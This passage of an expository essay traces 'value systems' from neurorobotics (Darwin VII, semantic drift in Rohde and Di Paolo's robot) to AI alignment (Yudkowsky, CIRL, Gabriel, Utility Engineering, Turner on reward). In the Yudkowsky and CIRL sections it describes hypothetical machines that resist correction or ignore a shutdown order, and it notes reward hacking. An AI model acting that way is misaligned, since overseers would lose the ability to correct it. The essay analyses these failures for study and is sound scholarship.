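Rohde and Di Paolo then used the estimator as a teacher. They fixed its connections and allowed only the three connections from the sensors to the motors to evolve. They now selected the networks that produced the highest estimates, whatever the robot was doing, instead of selecting by its distance to the light.

The robot's light-seeking got worse quickly, although its connections had barely changed. After 50 generations, it avoided the light and moved around it in a large circle. The table shows why this behavior is attractive. A robot that seeks the light gets an estimate of about 0 while it searches and 0.5 on each straight stretch, but one that circles at a distance with the light always on its left can get 0.8 at every step.

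Rohde and Di Paolo call this semantic drift. The estimator's output indicated success only while the robot moved in its original way. Learning from the output changed how the robot moved, so the output came to indicate something else, but it continued to shape the movement. AI researchers use the term reward hacking for a similar failure, in which a system scores well while defeating the purpose of the score. Here, however, the score had been accurate until the robot started to learn from it.

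A further experiment helps to explain why the decline was so fast. Robots evolved both to seek light and to estimate their success were worse at seeking than robots evolved only to seek, so Rohde and Di Paolo suspected that the two abilities interfered with each other. They took good light-seekers and evolved an estimator for them, keeping movement fixed in some robots and letting it evolve in others. On average, the robots with fixed movement were better at both seeking and estimating. Rohde and Di Paolo had expected the opposite, since the other robots could adjust their movements to make estimation easier. Good estimates evidently needed a stable way of moving, and small random changes in behavior were enough to spoil them.

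Rohde and Di Paolo also let the estimator send signals to other neurons. In some of these networks, light-seeking depended on the estimator, because it slowed the right motor when the right sensor lost the light and so helped the robot turn left. A neuroscientist recording from that neuron would find that its activity rose with success and could easily take it for a value system, but it was passing on an inverted signal from the right sensor. Rohde and Di Paolo use this result to question what researchers can conclude from finding brain cells that respond to important events. Such cells may be active during success without evaluating anything.

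### How far the result reaches

In a later paper, *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) admit that the decline was "hardly surprising" and say the experiment shows that a value system isn't guaranteed to work without further assumptions. This is a better statement of the result than the original paper's description of the experiments as illustrating the "impossibility" of combining a separate value module with embodied behavior, because a test on one small robot can show only that the combination may fail.

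Evolution had selected this estimator to be accurate for a robot that moved in one particular way, not to teach a robot or to recognize success in one that moved differently. With only on-off sensors, the estimator also had to rely largely on the robot's habits. With a brightness sensor, it could have used a signal that grows stronger near the light however the robot gets there, and selecting for a high estimate would then have kept leading the robot toward the light.

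Darwin VII's taste sensors work like the brightness sensor. A metal cube conducts electricity equally well whether the robot approaches it from the left or the right, and nothing the robot learns can alter the wiring from the gripper to the value area. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that designers can fix the meaning of a value signal in this way, and cite a 1995 robot from Edelman's group as an example. They object only that the designers must specify the meaning beforehand.

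Evolution is also an imperfect substitute for learning. In the experiment, selection favored any network with a high estimate. Darwin VII has no comparable pressure to increase its value signal. The signal rises after bad tastes as well as good ones, and the robot learns to back away from objects that taste bad. Rohde and Di Paolo define a value system as producing a "bipolar performance signal", positive for success and negative for failure. Darwin X's learning signal roughly fits this definition, but Darwin VII's doesn't.

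Rohde and Di Paolo describe value systems as parts that do not adapt, at least not through their own judgments. But Friston, Tononi and colleagues had already made an adaptive value system in 1994, and Darwin V followed. Such systems are more exposed to semantic drift because their acquired values depend on the machine's behavior. In Darwin X, a place predicts the platform only if the robot usually goes from there to the platform. If the robot's habits change, the prediction can become false. A learner therefore has to keep correcting its predictions as its behavior changes, which it can do as long as the reward stays reliable. Rohde and Di Paolo changed the behavior but froze the estimator and gave it no reward with which to correct its predictions, so those predictions were bound to go out of date.

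However, fixed wiring is easier to arrange in a robot than in an animal. A living body constantly replaces its material, so Di Paolo and colleagues say that anyone who offers value systems as a theory of brains has to explain how one circuit keeps its meaning while everything around it changes. Rohde and Di Paolo deny that a structure like the ones Edelman describes could be where meaning arises, though they don't deny that brains have such structures or that these play an important part in adaptation. They also doubt that a fixed value system could account for new values in situations that an animal's ancestors never met. Acquired value only partly answers this doubt, since Darwin V could come to respond to a sound only because the sound predicted a taste that the engineers had chosen.

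### Value as whatever keeps the organism going

Barandiaran and Di Paolo's group look for the source of value in the whole organism. Di Paolo's group belongs to the enactive school of cognitive science, which holds that organisms create meaning by acting to keep themselves alive. The group defines the value of a situation as how far it affects the survival of a process that maintains itself and could fail. Metabolism is the basic example. Food is good for an animal because the animal would break down without it, whether or not any circuit responds to food.

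They test the idea of built-in values by imagining a mutation. If a gene produced the value "food is good", a mutant gene could presumably produce "poison is good", and poison would then be good for the mutant even as it died, which they find absurd. Edelman, who wrote that values are arbitrary, could reply that natural selection would remove the mutant. But that reply assumes that the mutant's value system is wrong about something, and the enactive definition specifies what that is.

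In another of their examples, a patient takes increasing doses of a drug until the doses would kill most people. The patient's body comes to depend on the drug, so stopping it would be fatal. The drug's value to the patient has reversed because the patient's whole metabolism has changed, and no module assigned it a new value. Di Paolo and colleagues say that locating value in one brain structure is like saying a car's speed is in the gas pedal.

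These examples show that what is good for an organism is distinct from what a signal in its brain indicates, but they don't show that the organism can do without the signal. An animal can't wait to find out whether a berry damages its metabolism, so something in it has to respond to the taste. Di Paolo and colleagues allow that specific structures may play a fundamental role in such appraisals.

Their own working example, which Di Paolo published in 2000, is a robot that also seeks light but has no value module. Each neuron has a target range of activity and changes its connections when it leaves that range. An evolutionary process selected networks that approached lights while keeping their neurons in range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, a change the robot had never encountered during evolution. At first the robot drove away from lights, its neurons left their target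 ranges, and its connections kept changing until it was approaching lights again.

Barandiaran proposes this kind of self-regulation as a general-purpose value system, although no separate module does the evaluating. His simulated agents foraged among food sources that could be nourishing or poisonous. Encounters that mattered for their survival changed their connections, and these changes determined which strategy they adopted.

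Recovering from swapped sensors is impressive, and it avoids the weakness of the estimator, whose meaning depended on one way of moving. But the experimenter still decided that light was good, by selecting robots that approached it. Without that selection, a robot could have kept its neurons in range while sitting in the dark. Rutkowska had noticed this problem in 1996, when she compared Darwin III's value scheme to the fitness functions that researchers use to evolve robots. The robot, which Di Paolo and colleagues call a first step, also has nothing like an animal's stake in finding food, because neither it nor its neurons will break down if it never finds a light.

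Di Paolo and colleagues also disagree with the view that all value comes down to survival. Addiction may have a metabolic explanation, they say, but smoking isn't about survival in the way that breathing is. People can hold values that conflict with staying alive, and they say it is still a mystery how these different values combine in one person.

### Value as evidence

Karl Friston, who had led the 1994 work on acquired value, later proposed to do without reward as a basic concept. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, asked whether adaptive behavior requires reward at all. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, answer that an agent can act on expectations about what it will sense. The value of a sensation *s* is

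$$\text{value}(s) = \ln P(s \mid m)$$

where *P*(*s* | *m*) is the probability of that sensation according to *m*, the agent's internal model of how its sensations arise. Statisticians call this quantity log evidence for the model, and its negative is the sensation's surprise. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. Feeling warm then has a value of ln 0.9, or about −0.1, and feeling cold has a value of about −2.3. The animal moves toward warmth because its model predicts that it will be warm, and by moving it makes the prediction come true.

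Friston, Adams and Montague add to this rule that agents also act to reduce their uncertainty about what is causing their sensations. This gives an agent a reason to look around, whereas the rule alone might seem to favor staying somewhere dull. They use this idea to simulate the eye movements of someone searching a scene. The result resembles the curiosity of developmental robots, although in those robots curiosity was built in as a reward.

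Friston and his co-authors argue that value functions are circular. If the best behavior is whatever maximizes value, and value is whatever the best behavior maximizes, neither explains the other. This is a fair criticism of an observer who watches an animal and then invents a ranking to fit its choices. It doesn't apply to Darwin VII, because the engineers chose the tastes before the robot did anything. They could have predicted that it would learn to approach striped blocks, and the prediction could have failed.

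Putting value into the agent's model removes the separate judge that Rutkowska complained of, but not the need to choose what the agent will seek. In the example, the values of warmth and cold differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, and an engineer could produce the same preference by giving warmth a reward 2.2 higher than cold. Friston, Adams and Montague show that prior beliefs, the expectations an agent starts with, can specify any optimal policy, and they say they want to fit the standard theory within a larger one. They suggest that slower processes, including learning, development and ultimately natural selection, shape these expectations, though Rutkowska would probably object that this only moves the question of where value comes from to another process.

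Neuroroboticists have largely kept value systems. In an editorial introducing nine papers, including the 2012 article, Krichmar and Röhrbein say that an organism needs a value system to adapt when something important happens. They do not discuss semantic drift. In another of the nine papers, Bolado-Gomez and Gurney model dopamine as a signal of surprise that helps a virtual robot discover new actions. Philosophers and neuroscientists who think that brains compute a single scale of value also still start from reward. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes reinforcement learning as beginning with a reward function, specified in advance, that lists and weights an agent's basic aims, such as nourishment and safety.

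Friston himself has worked on models that include reward. In *A Bayesian model of context-sensitive value attribution* (2016), Rigoli, Friston and colleagues propose that the brain judges a reward against what it expected in that context, and gives the difference more weight when the expectation was reliable. The same payment can therefore feel good after a run of small payments and disappointing after a run of large ones. They explain how context changes a reward's value, but assume that the payment is rewarding to begin with.

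## Values in AI alignment: what a machine's choices should serve

Edelman could choose arbitrarily whether Darwin VII prefers stripes or blobs, because little depends on it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) considers a machine whose preferences would matter enormously. He expects AI systems to improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence, so he rejects any safeguard that requires the machine to be fairly stupid or to believe something false. He also thinks it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force.

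Yudkowsky distinguishes a machine's goals, which he calls content, from how it acquires them and from the design that makes it want to keep learning and accept correction. He calls theorizing about content "worse than useless" without a theory of the other two. Programmers will almost certainly get some of the content wrong, so the machine has to be able to recover from their mistakes.

### Means and ends

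In this design, a supergoal is an outcome the machine treats as good in itself. A subgoal is good only because the machine predicts it will lead to a supergoal. For example, opening the car door is a subgoal of driving to work. In chess, capturing pieces is a subgoal of winning, and a program that distinguishes the two avoids the mistake Sutton and Barto warn about, which is capturing pieces even when doing so loses the game.

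A machine that values a goal also values whatever it believes will bring that goal about, in proportion to how likely the cause is to work. If a supergoal is worth 100 and an action has a 76% chance of achieving it, the action is worth 76, minus any drawbacks. A machine whose goal is a wet sponge will set the sponge on fire if it believes that fire makes sponges wet. Once it learns that water does this and fire doesn't, it uses water instead, but its goal stays the same.

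A subgoal's desirability is thus a prediction, like a value function in reinforcement learning. The analogy between a supergoal and a reward is weaker, because a supergoal describes a state of the world.

Yudkowsky later regretted the term. In *Fake Utility Functions* he explains that by "super" he meant only "parent", but some readers went looking for a single rule from which all ethics would follow. He points out that a utility function can have any number of terms, and that insofar as people have values, they have many.

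### Learning without pain or pleasure

Yudkowsky treats pain as negative feedback that makes whatever happened in the mind before a bad outcome less likely to happen again. He calls such an automatic system enormously adaptive for an animal that can't reason about its mistakes. A machine that can reason could make such corrections deliberately. If it trips over a banana peel because something distracted it, it can work out what went wrong and give that distraction less priority.

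He argues that even a simpler machine could get most of the benefit from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. In his example, an AI values a loud noise at 100 and has a camera, a microphone and control of a monitor. During a storm it observes that flashes of light come before thunder, and it becomes 80% confident that flashes cause noise. If they do, it expects a flash to produce noise 95% of the time. Flashing the monitor therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, minus 1 for the act of flashing.

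The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. It had expected silence in 24 of 100 cases. In 4 of those, flashes do cause noise but this one failed, and in the other 20, flashes don't cause noise. Its confidence that flashes cause noise drops to 4/24, or about 17%. The last column below also allows for the small chance of real lightning.

| Failed flashes | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Net worth of another try |
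|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 74.24 |
| 1 | 17% | 14.99 |
| 2 | 1% | −0.06 |

After two failures the AI stops, although nothing in it resembles pain or frustration.

Yudkowsky contrasts this AI with one in which desirability spreads by association. Such a system would come to value flashes because they accompany thunder, and would keep flashing the monitor even when no noise followed. The toy value system described earlier had this flaw, since its light gained value even when no taste came. Temporal-difference learning doesn't have it. If a learner started with a value of 76 for flashing and moved that value halfway toward each result, it would fall below the cost of 1 after seven failures. Both this learner and Yudkowsky's AI would stop flashing the monitor, but only Yudkowsky's AI represents its goals separately from its beliefs about how to achieve them.

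Yudkowsky treats curiosity the same way. Oudeyer and colleagues made learning progress a reward, but Yudkowsky says exploration can be a subgoal that the machine pursues because it expects discoveries. If the programmers told it, with 98% confidence, that exploring pays off hugely about once in a thousand tries, it would take 1,694 failures in a row to lower its confidence to 90%, and 8,483 to lower it to 1%. Such a machine could explore as persistently as one with a built-in drive.

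He also claims that a well-designed causal goal system can match any feature of an associative one and would never be more than 1% slower. He presents these claims as a challenge to other designers. The thunder example shows how a machine would reason once it has good hypotheses about causes. But a robot with a camera and a gripper first has to form those hypotheses, and Edelman's group was working on that problem.

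### Programmers as fallible witnesses

Programmers could simply write in the machine's supergoals, but Yudkowsky thinks that this would make the machine resist correction. Suppose it has three supergoals and the programmers want to delete the third. The machine predicts that its future self will pursue all three of its current supergoals only if it stops the programmers, so it stops them.

His remedy is to have the machine treat its supergoals as hypotheses about "Friendliness", something outside itself that the machine's current description captures only roughly. He calls this external reference semantics. What the programmers tell the machine is then evidence about Friendliness, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

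In his example, the machine assigns a 90% probability to an action being Friendly. It considers 100,000 possible cases and estimates what the programmers would do in each.

| | Programmers call it Friendly | Programmers call it unFriendly | Programmers say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| The action is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmers call the action unFriendly, that single statement raises the machine's probability that it is unFriendly from 10% to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9%. If they say nothing, the machine's probability that the action is Friendly rises from 90% to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to remark on bad actions than on good ones.

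The result depends heavily on the 9 in the middle column, which is based on the assumption that programmers condemn only one in 10,000 Friendly actions. If they condemned one in ten, the 9 would become 9,000, and their objection would leave the machine at 50%. So the machine accepts correction only to the extent that it considers the programmers reliable.

Yudkowsky accepts this and tells programmers to be honest. If they label statements as 99% certain and one in five turns out to be wrong, the machine will learn to read "99%" as 80%. The machine's trust is also circular at first, because it has only the programmers' word that they are reliable. If it later caught them lying about something basic, it would have reason to doubt nearly everything they had taught it.

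A harder problem for this design is making the machine's confidence in each goal a real probability. A programmer could store a number called a "probability" beside each goal and raise or lower it whenever somebody types a correction. Yudkowsky warns that this number would only measure how strongly the machine pursues the goal, and that the machine's real goal would probably become whatever event changes the number. For the number to be a probability, "Friendliness" has to refer to something that both the machine and its programmers could be wrong about. Yudkowsky hopes that improved versions of human moral reasoning would largely converge, which would give the word something to refer to, but he does not show that they would.

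### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes what a machine should aim at. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A follows his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky wants the machine to extend this idea to humanity and act on what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wanted to be, and had "grown up farther together". It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Where the wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. The proposal assumes that a machine could predict how people's opinions would develop over years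 of education and argument, and that the results would agree often enough to be useful. *Convergence and Compromise*, from the research group Forethought, returns to part of this question by asking whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it.

### Why one missing value could spoil the rest

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also warns about simple goals with two examples. A machine built to maximize presses of a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward, and one trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes a later exchange in which he used the second example against the computer scientist Bill Hibbard.

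Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* makes the general argument. Here "value systems" has its alignment sense, meaning all the things that people value. The shorter published version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, concludes that the problem of Friendly AI can be solved, but not simply, and recommends that machines learn and inherit human values in detail.

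The argument starts from the claim that human values have many parts that don't reduce to one another. The LessWrong article *Complexity of value* cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship and novelty. A powerful machine will try to get as much as it can of whatever its goals include, and it has no reason to protect anything they leave out. Some parts of human value matter so much that leaving out even one could make the rest nearly worthless. The article's example is novelty, without which the best future might consist of people reliving a single perfect experience forever.

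Suppose a machine has 100 hours to fill with one-hour experiences. The best experience rates 10, and 99 others rate 9 each. If the machine's goals omit novelty, it repeats the best one 100 times, because it counts a total of 1,000 for that plan and only 901 for using each experience once. But if people get nothing from an experience after the first time, the repeated plan is worth 10 to them and the varied plan is worth 901. Even though the machine rated each experience correctly, people lose about 99% of the value they could have had because its goals omit novelty.

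A LessWrong commenter on the paper replied that efficient machines do exhibit boredom when they are exploring something unfamiliar. But as *In Praise of Boredom* points out, the machine in the example would explore only until it found the best experience. Evolution may have given people a taste for novelty because it helped them explore, but people now want a steady supply of new things for its own sake.

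The argument depends on how values combine. The loss in the example is so large because I assumed that repetition destroys value completely, but leaving out other values may do less harm. If a machine's goals left out a minor pleasure that didn't conflict with anything else, people might lose only that pleasure. The argument also requires a machine powerful enough to fill nearly everyone's time according to one fixed plan. When many people and institutions can object, they can correct an omission before it does much harm.

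A second article called *Complexity of value* argues that a machine trained to find correct answers to many different problems may learn a general ability to find the truth, which it can then apply to new problems. If goodness has no simple core that can be learned in the same way, a machine that behaves well on familiar problems could still behave badly on an unfamiliar one.

Passing human values on to machines also raises the question of which values to pass on. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them. Edelman used evolution's selection of an animal's values to explain how the animal could learn, whereas here the same kind of fact is a reason to ask whether people should keep the values they have.

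### Value alignment as a game between a person and a robot

The phrase "value alignment" spread mainly through Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, he wrote that the field should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He worried that a machine could be very good at making decisions while maximizing a utility function that left out something people care about.

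Two years later, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) expressed the aim mathematically. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain observed behavior. In its usual form, a robot watches an expert and adopts the expert's reward as its own. This isn't quite right for a helper, because a robot that sees someone enjoy coffee should bring that person coffee rather than want coffee itself.

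In the cooperative version, a person and a robot play a game in which they receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both try to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, R\big(s_t, a^{H}_t, a^{R}_t;\, \theta\big)\right]$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the situation at time *t*, *a<sup>H</sup>* is the person's action and *a<sup>R</sup>* is the robot's. The robot can't calculate this reward without guessing at θ, so everything the person does is useful evidence about θ. When SAIL's trainer pressed the "good" button to express approval, the press was itself the reward, whereas a robot playing this game would treat it as a clue about what the trainer wants.

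Suppose a robot can bring a person a striped cube or a blobbed one. The cube the person wants is worth 1 to them and the other is worth −1, and the robot is 60% confident that they want the striped one. If it brings the striped cube at once, the average result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It could instead wait for the person to point, but the delay subtracts 0.1. If people point at the cube they want 90% of the time, waiting and following their pointing gives an average of 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the robot waits.

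If the robot had started out 98% confident, it would still be 84% confident in stripes after the person pointed at the blobs. It would bring the striped cube either way, so it would have no reason to wait. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) describes a more serious version of this problem, in which errors in the robot's model of people can lead it to ignore an order to shut down. Yudkowsky's machine has the same weakness, because it accepts correction only while it thinks people are likely to be right.

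Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a person who wants a robot to understand their preferences shouldn't always do what would be best if they were acting alone. In their example, a person makes two office supplies as a demonstration, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose paperclips are worth 0.48 to the person and staples 0.52. Working alone, the person would make two staples. But the robot would conclude that the person strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If the person instead makes one of each to signal a near tie, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total value is 51.

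This works only if the robot knows how the person chooses. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that behavior alone isn't enough to separate what people want from how well they pursue it. Somebody who points at blobs may want blobs, or may want stripes and be bad at pointing. I avoided this problem in my example by assuming that people point correctly 90% of the time, and a real robot would need a similar assumption.

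### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

Even a robot that inferred θ perfectly would serve the person's preferences, which may not be the right target. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, by the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), distinguishes several things a machine might be aligned with. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit tells a household robot to buy cigarettes.

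| The robot follows | What it would consider |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The literal request |
| Expressed intentions | What the smoker meant, such as the usual brand |
| Revealed preferences | The smoker's habit of buying a pack every day |
| Informed preferences | What the smoker would want after thinking clearly about it |
| Interests | The smoker's health and well-being |
| Values | What the robot ought to do, which may also involve a child who breathes the smoke |

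A machine that follows instructions exactly can still do damage. One that goes by people's behavior may serve an addiction or a wish to harm somebody else, and one that looks after people's interests may become overbearing. Gabriel prefers to align machines with moral principles. Since people disagree about morality, he asks designers to look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the one true moral theory. They could, for instance, build on widely shared ideas about human rights.

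In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against aligning AI with human preferences. They argue that people often have no ready-made preferences and construct them from their values when they have to choose, and that some values can't be placed on a single scale. They want each AI system to follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. An AI medical assistant and an AI tutor would then follow different standards, as doctors and teachers do.

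In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell uses "preferences" for everything a person might care about, including other people and the distant future. This definition is broad enough to include moral concerns, but it also makes preferences much harder to infer from behavior, since a person's daily choices reveal little about what they want for the distant future.

### "Emergent value systems" in language models

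Some researchers now use "value system" to describe what a trained model already prefers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports "emergent value systems" in large language models, meaning consistent rankings of outcomes. This is again the alignment sense of the phrase.

In one study, researchers wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, so that a larger gap between two utilities meant a more reliable choice. The fitted utilities explained the choices better in more capable models. Circular preferences, which no utility function can represent, fell below 1% for the largest models. The researchers could also partly predict the utilities from the models' internal activity.

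Some of the rankings were disturbing. The researchers compared outcomes involving different numbers of people and estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned that finding in *Randomness, Not Representation*. The original questions had forced the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o usually gave one, and its apparent preference for some nationalities largely disappeared. A small but consistent tendency to pick one option can look like a strong preference if the model cannot answer that two lives are equal.

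This criticism weakens the exchange rates more than the finding about consistency, because a model that answered at random would not produce almost cycle-free rankings of 500 outcomes. But a consistent ranking can come from many sources, including patterns in the training text, and an observer can fit a utility function even to Darwin VII. To show that a language model has values in a stronger sense, researchers would need to find that the same ranking guides its actions as well as its answers when asked to choose between two sentences.

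### Values that developers write down

AI companies also publish documents about the values they want their models to have. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It relies more on good values and judgment than on strict rules, although it includes a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine human oversight, even where Claude's ethical judgment might favor doing so, because training could have given it mistaken values that it can't detect. Yudkowsky had a similar reason for wanting his machine to doubt its supergoals.

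OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, relies more on authority, ranking OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those above the instructions of users. In Gabriel's terms, it begins with instructions and intentions and limits them with principles. Both documents describe what the developers intend, and whether training produces models that fit the description has to be tested separately.

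The table compares this use of "values" with the value systems of the robots.

| | Value system (robotics) | Values (alignment) |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | A circuit or module, such as Darwin VII's value area | No particular part. They may appear in a utility function, an estimate of what people want, a written document or a pattern of choices. |
| Source | Evolution in animals and engineers in robots, with experience adding new triggers | People's statements, behavior and deliberation, or moral principles |
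| Function | Marks events as important and changes what the machine learns from them | Determines which outcomes and actions the machine should choose |
| Standard of error | The signal responds to the wrong events, or experience contradicts its predictions. | The machine's choices fail to serve what people want, what is good for them or what is right. |

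## Does a reward signal settle what a learner comes to value?

Developers who have written down the values they want in a machine still have to train it to have them, often with a reward, a number that goes up when the machine behaves well. Some researchers expect that a well-chosen reward and enough experience will produce the dispositions the designers want. *Reward Is Enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh and colleagues, proposes that maximizing reward is enough to drive the abilities studied as intelligence. This claim concerns abilities more than values, but it encourages the hope that the right reward will also produce the right aims. Other researchers answer that many internal aims fit the same training history, and that the reward gives no basis for favoring one aim over another that earned the same amount.

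Both sides accept that reward changes behavior and that a badly chosen reward gives bad results. They disagree about whether a reward that was correct on every occasion in training determines what the learner will pursue when circumstances change.

### Four rules that fit the same training

In Darwin VII's training, stripes and a high tone always went with a good taste, and blobs and a low tone with a bad one. According to *Supporting Online Material for Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007), the patterns on top of the blocks were removable, so the researchers could easily have made a striped block with a low tone. The question is what a trained robot might do with such a block.

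| Rule the robot might have learned | Stripes, high tone | Blobs, low tone | Stripes, low tone | Blobs, high tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the stripes | Approach | Retreat | Approach | Retreat |
| Follow the high tone | Approach | Retreat | Retreat | Approach |
| Approach if either sign is good | Approach | Retreat | Approach | Approach |
| Approach only if both signs are good | Approach | Retreat | Retreat | Retreat |

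Training contains only the blocks in the first two columns, and all four rules get those right. A thousand more blocks of the same two kinds would not help tell the rules apart, because every rule would get those right too.

The number of rules grows very quickly with the number of cues. If *k* cues each have two forms and always agree in training, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible kinds of block, and training includes two of them. A rule can assign approach or retreat to each of the others, so the number of rules that fit is

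$$2^{\,2^k-2}$$

This gives 4 rules for two cues, 64 for three and more than a billion for five. Most of the billion are so complicated that a learner that favors simple rules would never arrive at them. But then the reward is only part of what determines the rule, because the learner's preference for simplicity has also narrowed the options. Even that preference can't narrow them to one, since following stripes is about as simple as following a tone.

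If Darwin VII met a mixed block, with stripes that favor approach and a low tone that favors retreat, its response would depend on how strongly each drives the motor areas. Sight and sound both feed the two motor areas, and the robot acts only when one area's activity exceeds the other's by more than 0.3. Suppose that after training the stripes add 0.6 to approach and the low tone adds 0.2 to retreat. The difference is 0.4, so the robot approaches the block. If the figures were 0.5 and 0.3, the difference would be 0.2 and the robot would do neither. These strengths depend on the value signal, but also on how many connections each sense has and how active its units are. Neither Edelman's article nor its supplement describes a trial with mixed blocks.

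### What happened when the tastes changed

Edelman's group separated stripes from good taste in another way, by switching the blocks' tastes after training. Edelman describes the robots' relearning in one sentence and doesn't say how many blocks it took.

Whether the robot's behavior follows taste or stripes depends on whether it is still learning. The robot can't taste the first switched block from a distance, so it approaches the stripes. If it is still learning, it stops approaching them after enough bad tastes. The temporal-difference learner described earlier would need only two bad tastes to give stripes a negative value. But if the engineers had turned off learning at the end of training, the robot would go on approaching stripes indefinitely.

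Continued learning thus answers part of the underdetermination argument, since later rewards can correct an aim that earlier rewards left open. However, the correction comes only after a mistake. This does little harm when the mistake is gripping the wrong cube, but Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that nobody could stop after its first serious mistake. Correction also requires the learner to keep encountering relevant evidence, which a robot that backs away from blobs seldom does. Darwin VII still made some errors after training, and these may have exposed it to that evidence.

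Darwin VII's ordinary training results show that it did not learn to seek activity in its value area, although the value signal helped to shape its preference. That area responds to bad tastes as well as good ones, so if the robot had learned to seek activity there, gripping a bad-tasting blobbed block would have served it as well as gripping a good-tasting striped one. Instead, it learned to retreat from blobs.

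Darwin X's search behavior doesn't show whether it learned to value a place or the platform hidden there. Edelman reports that when the group removed the platform, a trained Darwin X concentrated its search where the platform had been, as a trained rat does. But the place and the platform had coincided throughout training, and the robot could detect the platform only when directly over it, so it would search the same spot whichever it valued. A better test would be to let the robot detect the platform somewhere else and see whether it left the old place.

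### Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal

In his July 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a learner trained by reward need not come to value reward itself. His example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "The pizza shop is nearby". Most of these thoughts are about pizza, friends and shops. Reward can't strengthen a thought the person never had, but if the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would grow stronger, and the person might gradually come to care about reward itself.

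Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something pleasant that everyone would want. He replaces it with "cognition-updater". Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press strengthens whatever the robot was doing. The robot becomes good at spotting and grabbing trash. Later it discovers that the button causes these updates, and it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of collecting trash. If it has come to care about collecting trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

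He strictly defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Earning a lot of reward isn't enough to qualify.

Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it did not produce animals that try to maximize their genetic fitness. Selection for reward is also selection for everything that goes with it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. Reward itself is therefore one more cue that fits the training, like the cues in the table of block rules.

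The mathematics of reinforcement learning seems to support the objection, since some learning methods provably find the behavior that earns the most reward. To show what these proofs require, Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Say the drug is 100 steps away and gives a reward of 1,000, while ordinary life gives 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, ordinary life is worth 100 in total and the trip is worth 1,000 × 0.99<sup>99</sup>, or about 370, so the best policy is to travel and take the drug. A method that keeps updating its estimates for every situation will find this policy. A person who has never tried the drug and doesn't intend to will not find it, and Turner expects the same of any AI system that explores sensibly, since one that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

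Turner's argument shows that reinforcement learning does not by itself make a learner want reward. It also gives designers no reason to expect that the learner will want the task instead, because "reach red objects" fits the reward history as well as "reach the goal". He advises designers to treat reward as a schedule for strengthening certain kinds of thinking, not as a description of what they want. He also suggests keeping the reward button away from a young AI until it can foresee what pressing it would do.

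### Learners to which the argument may not apply

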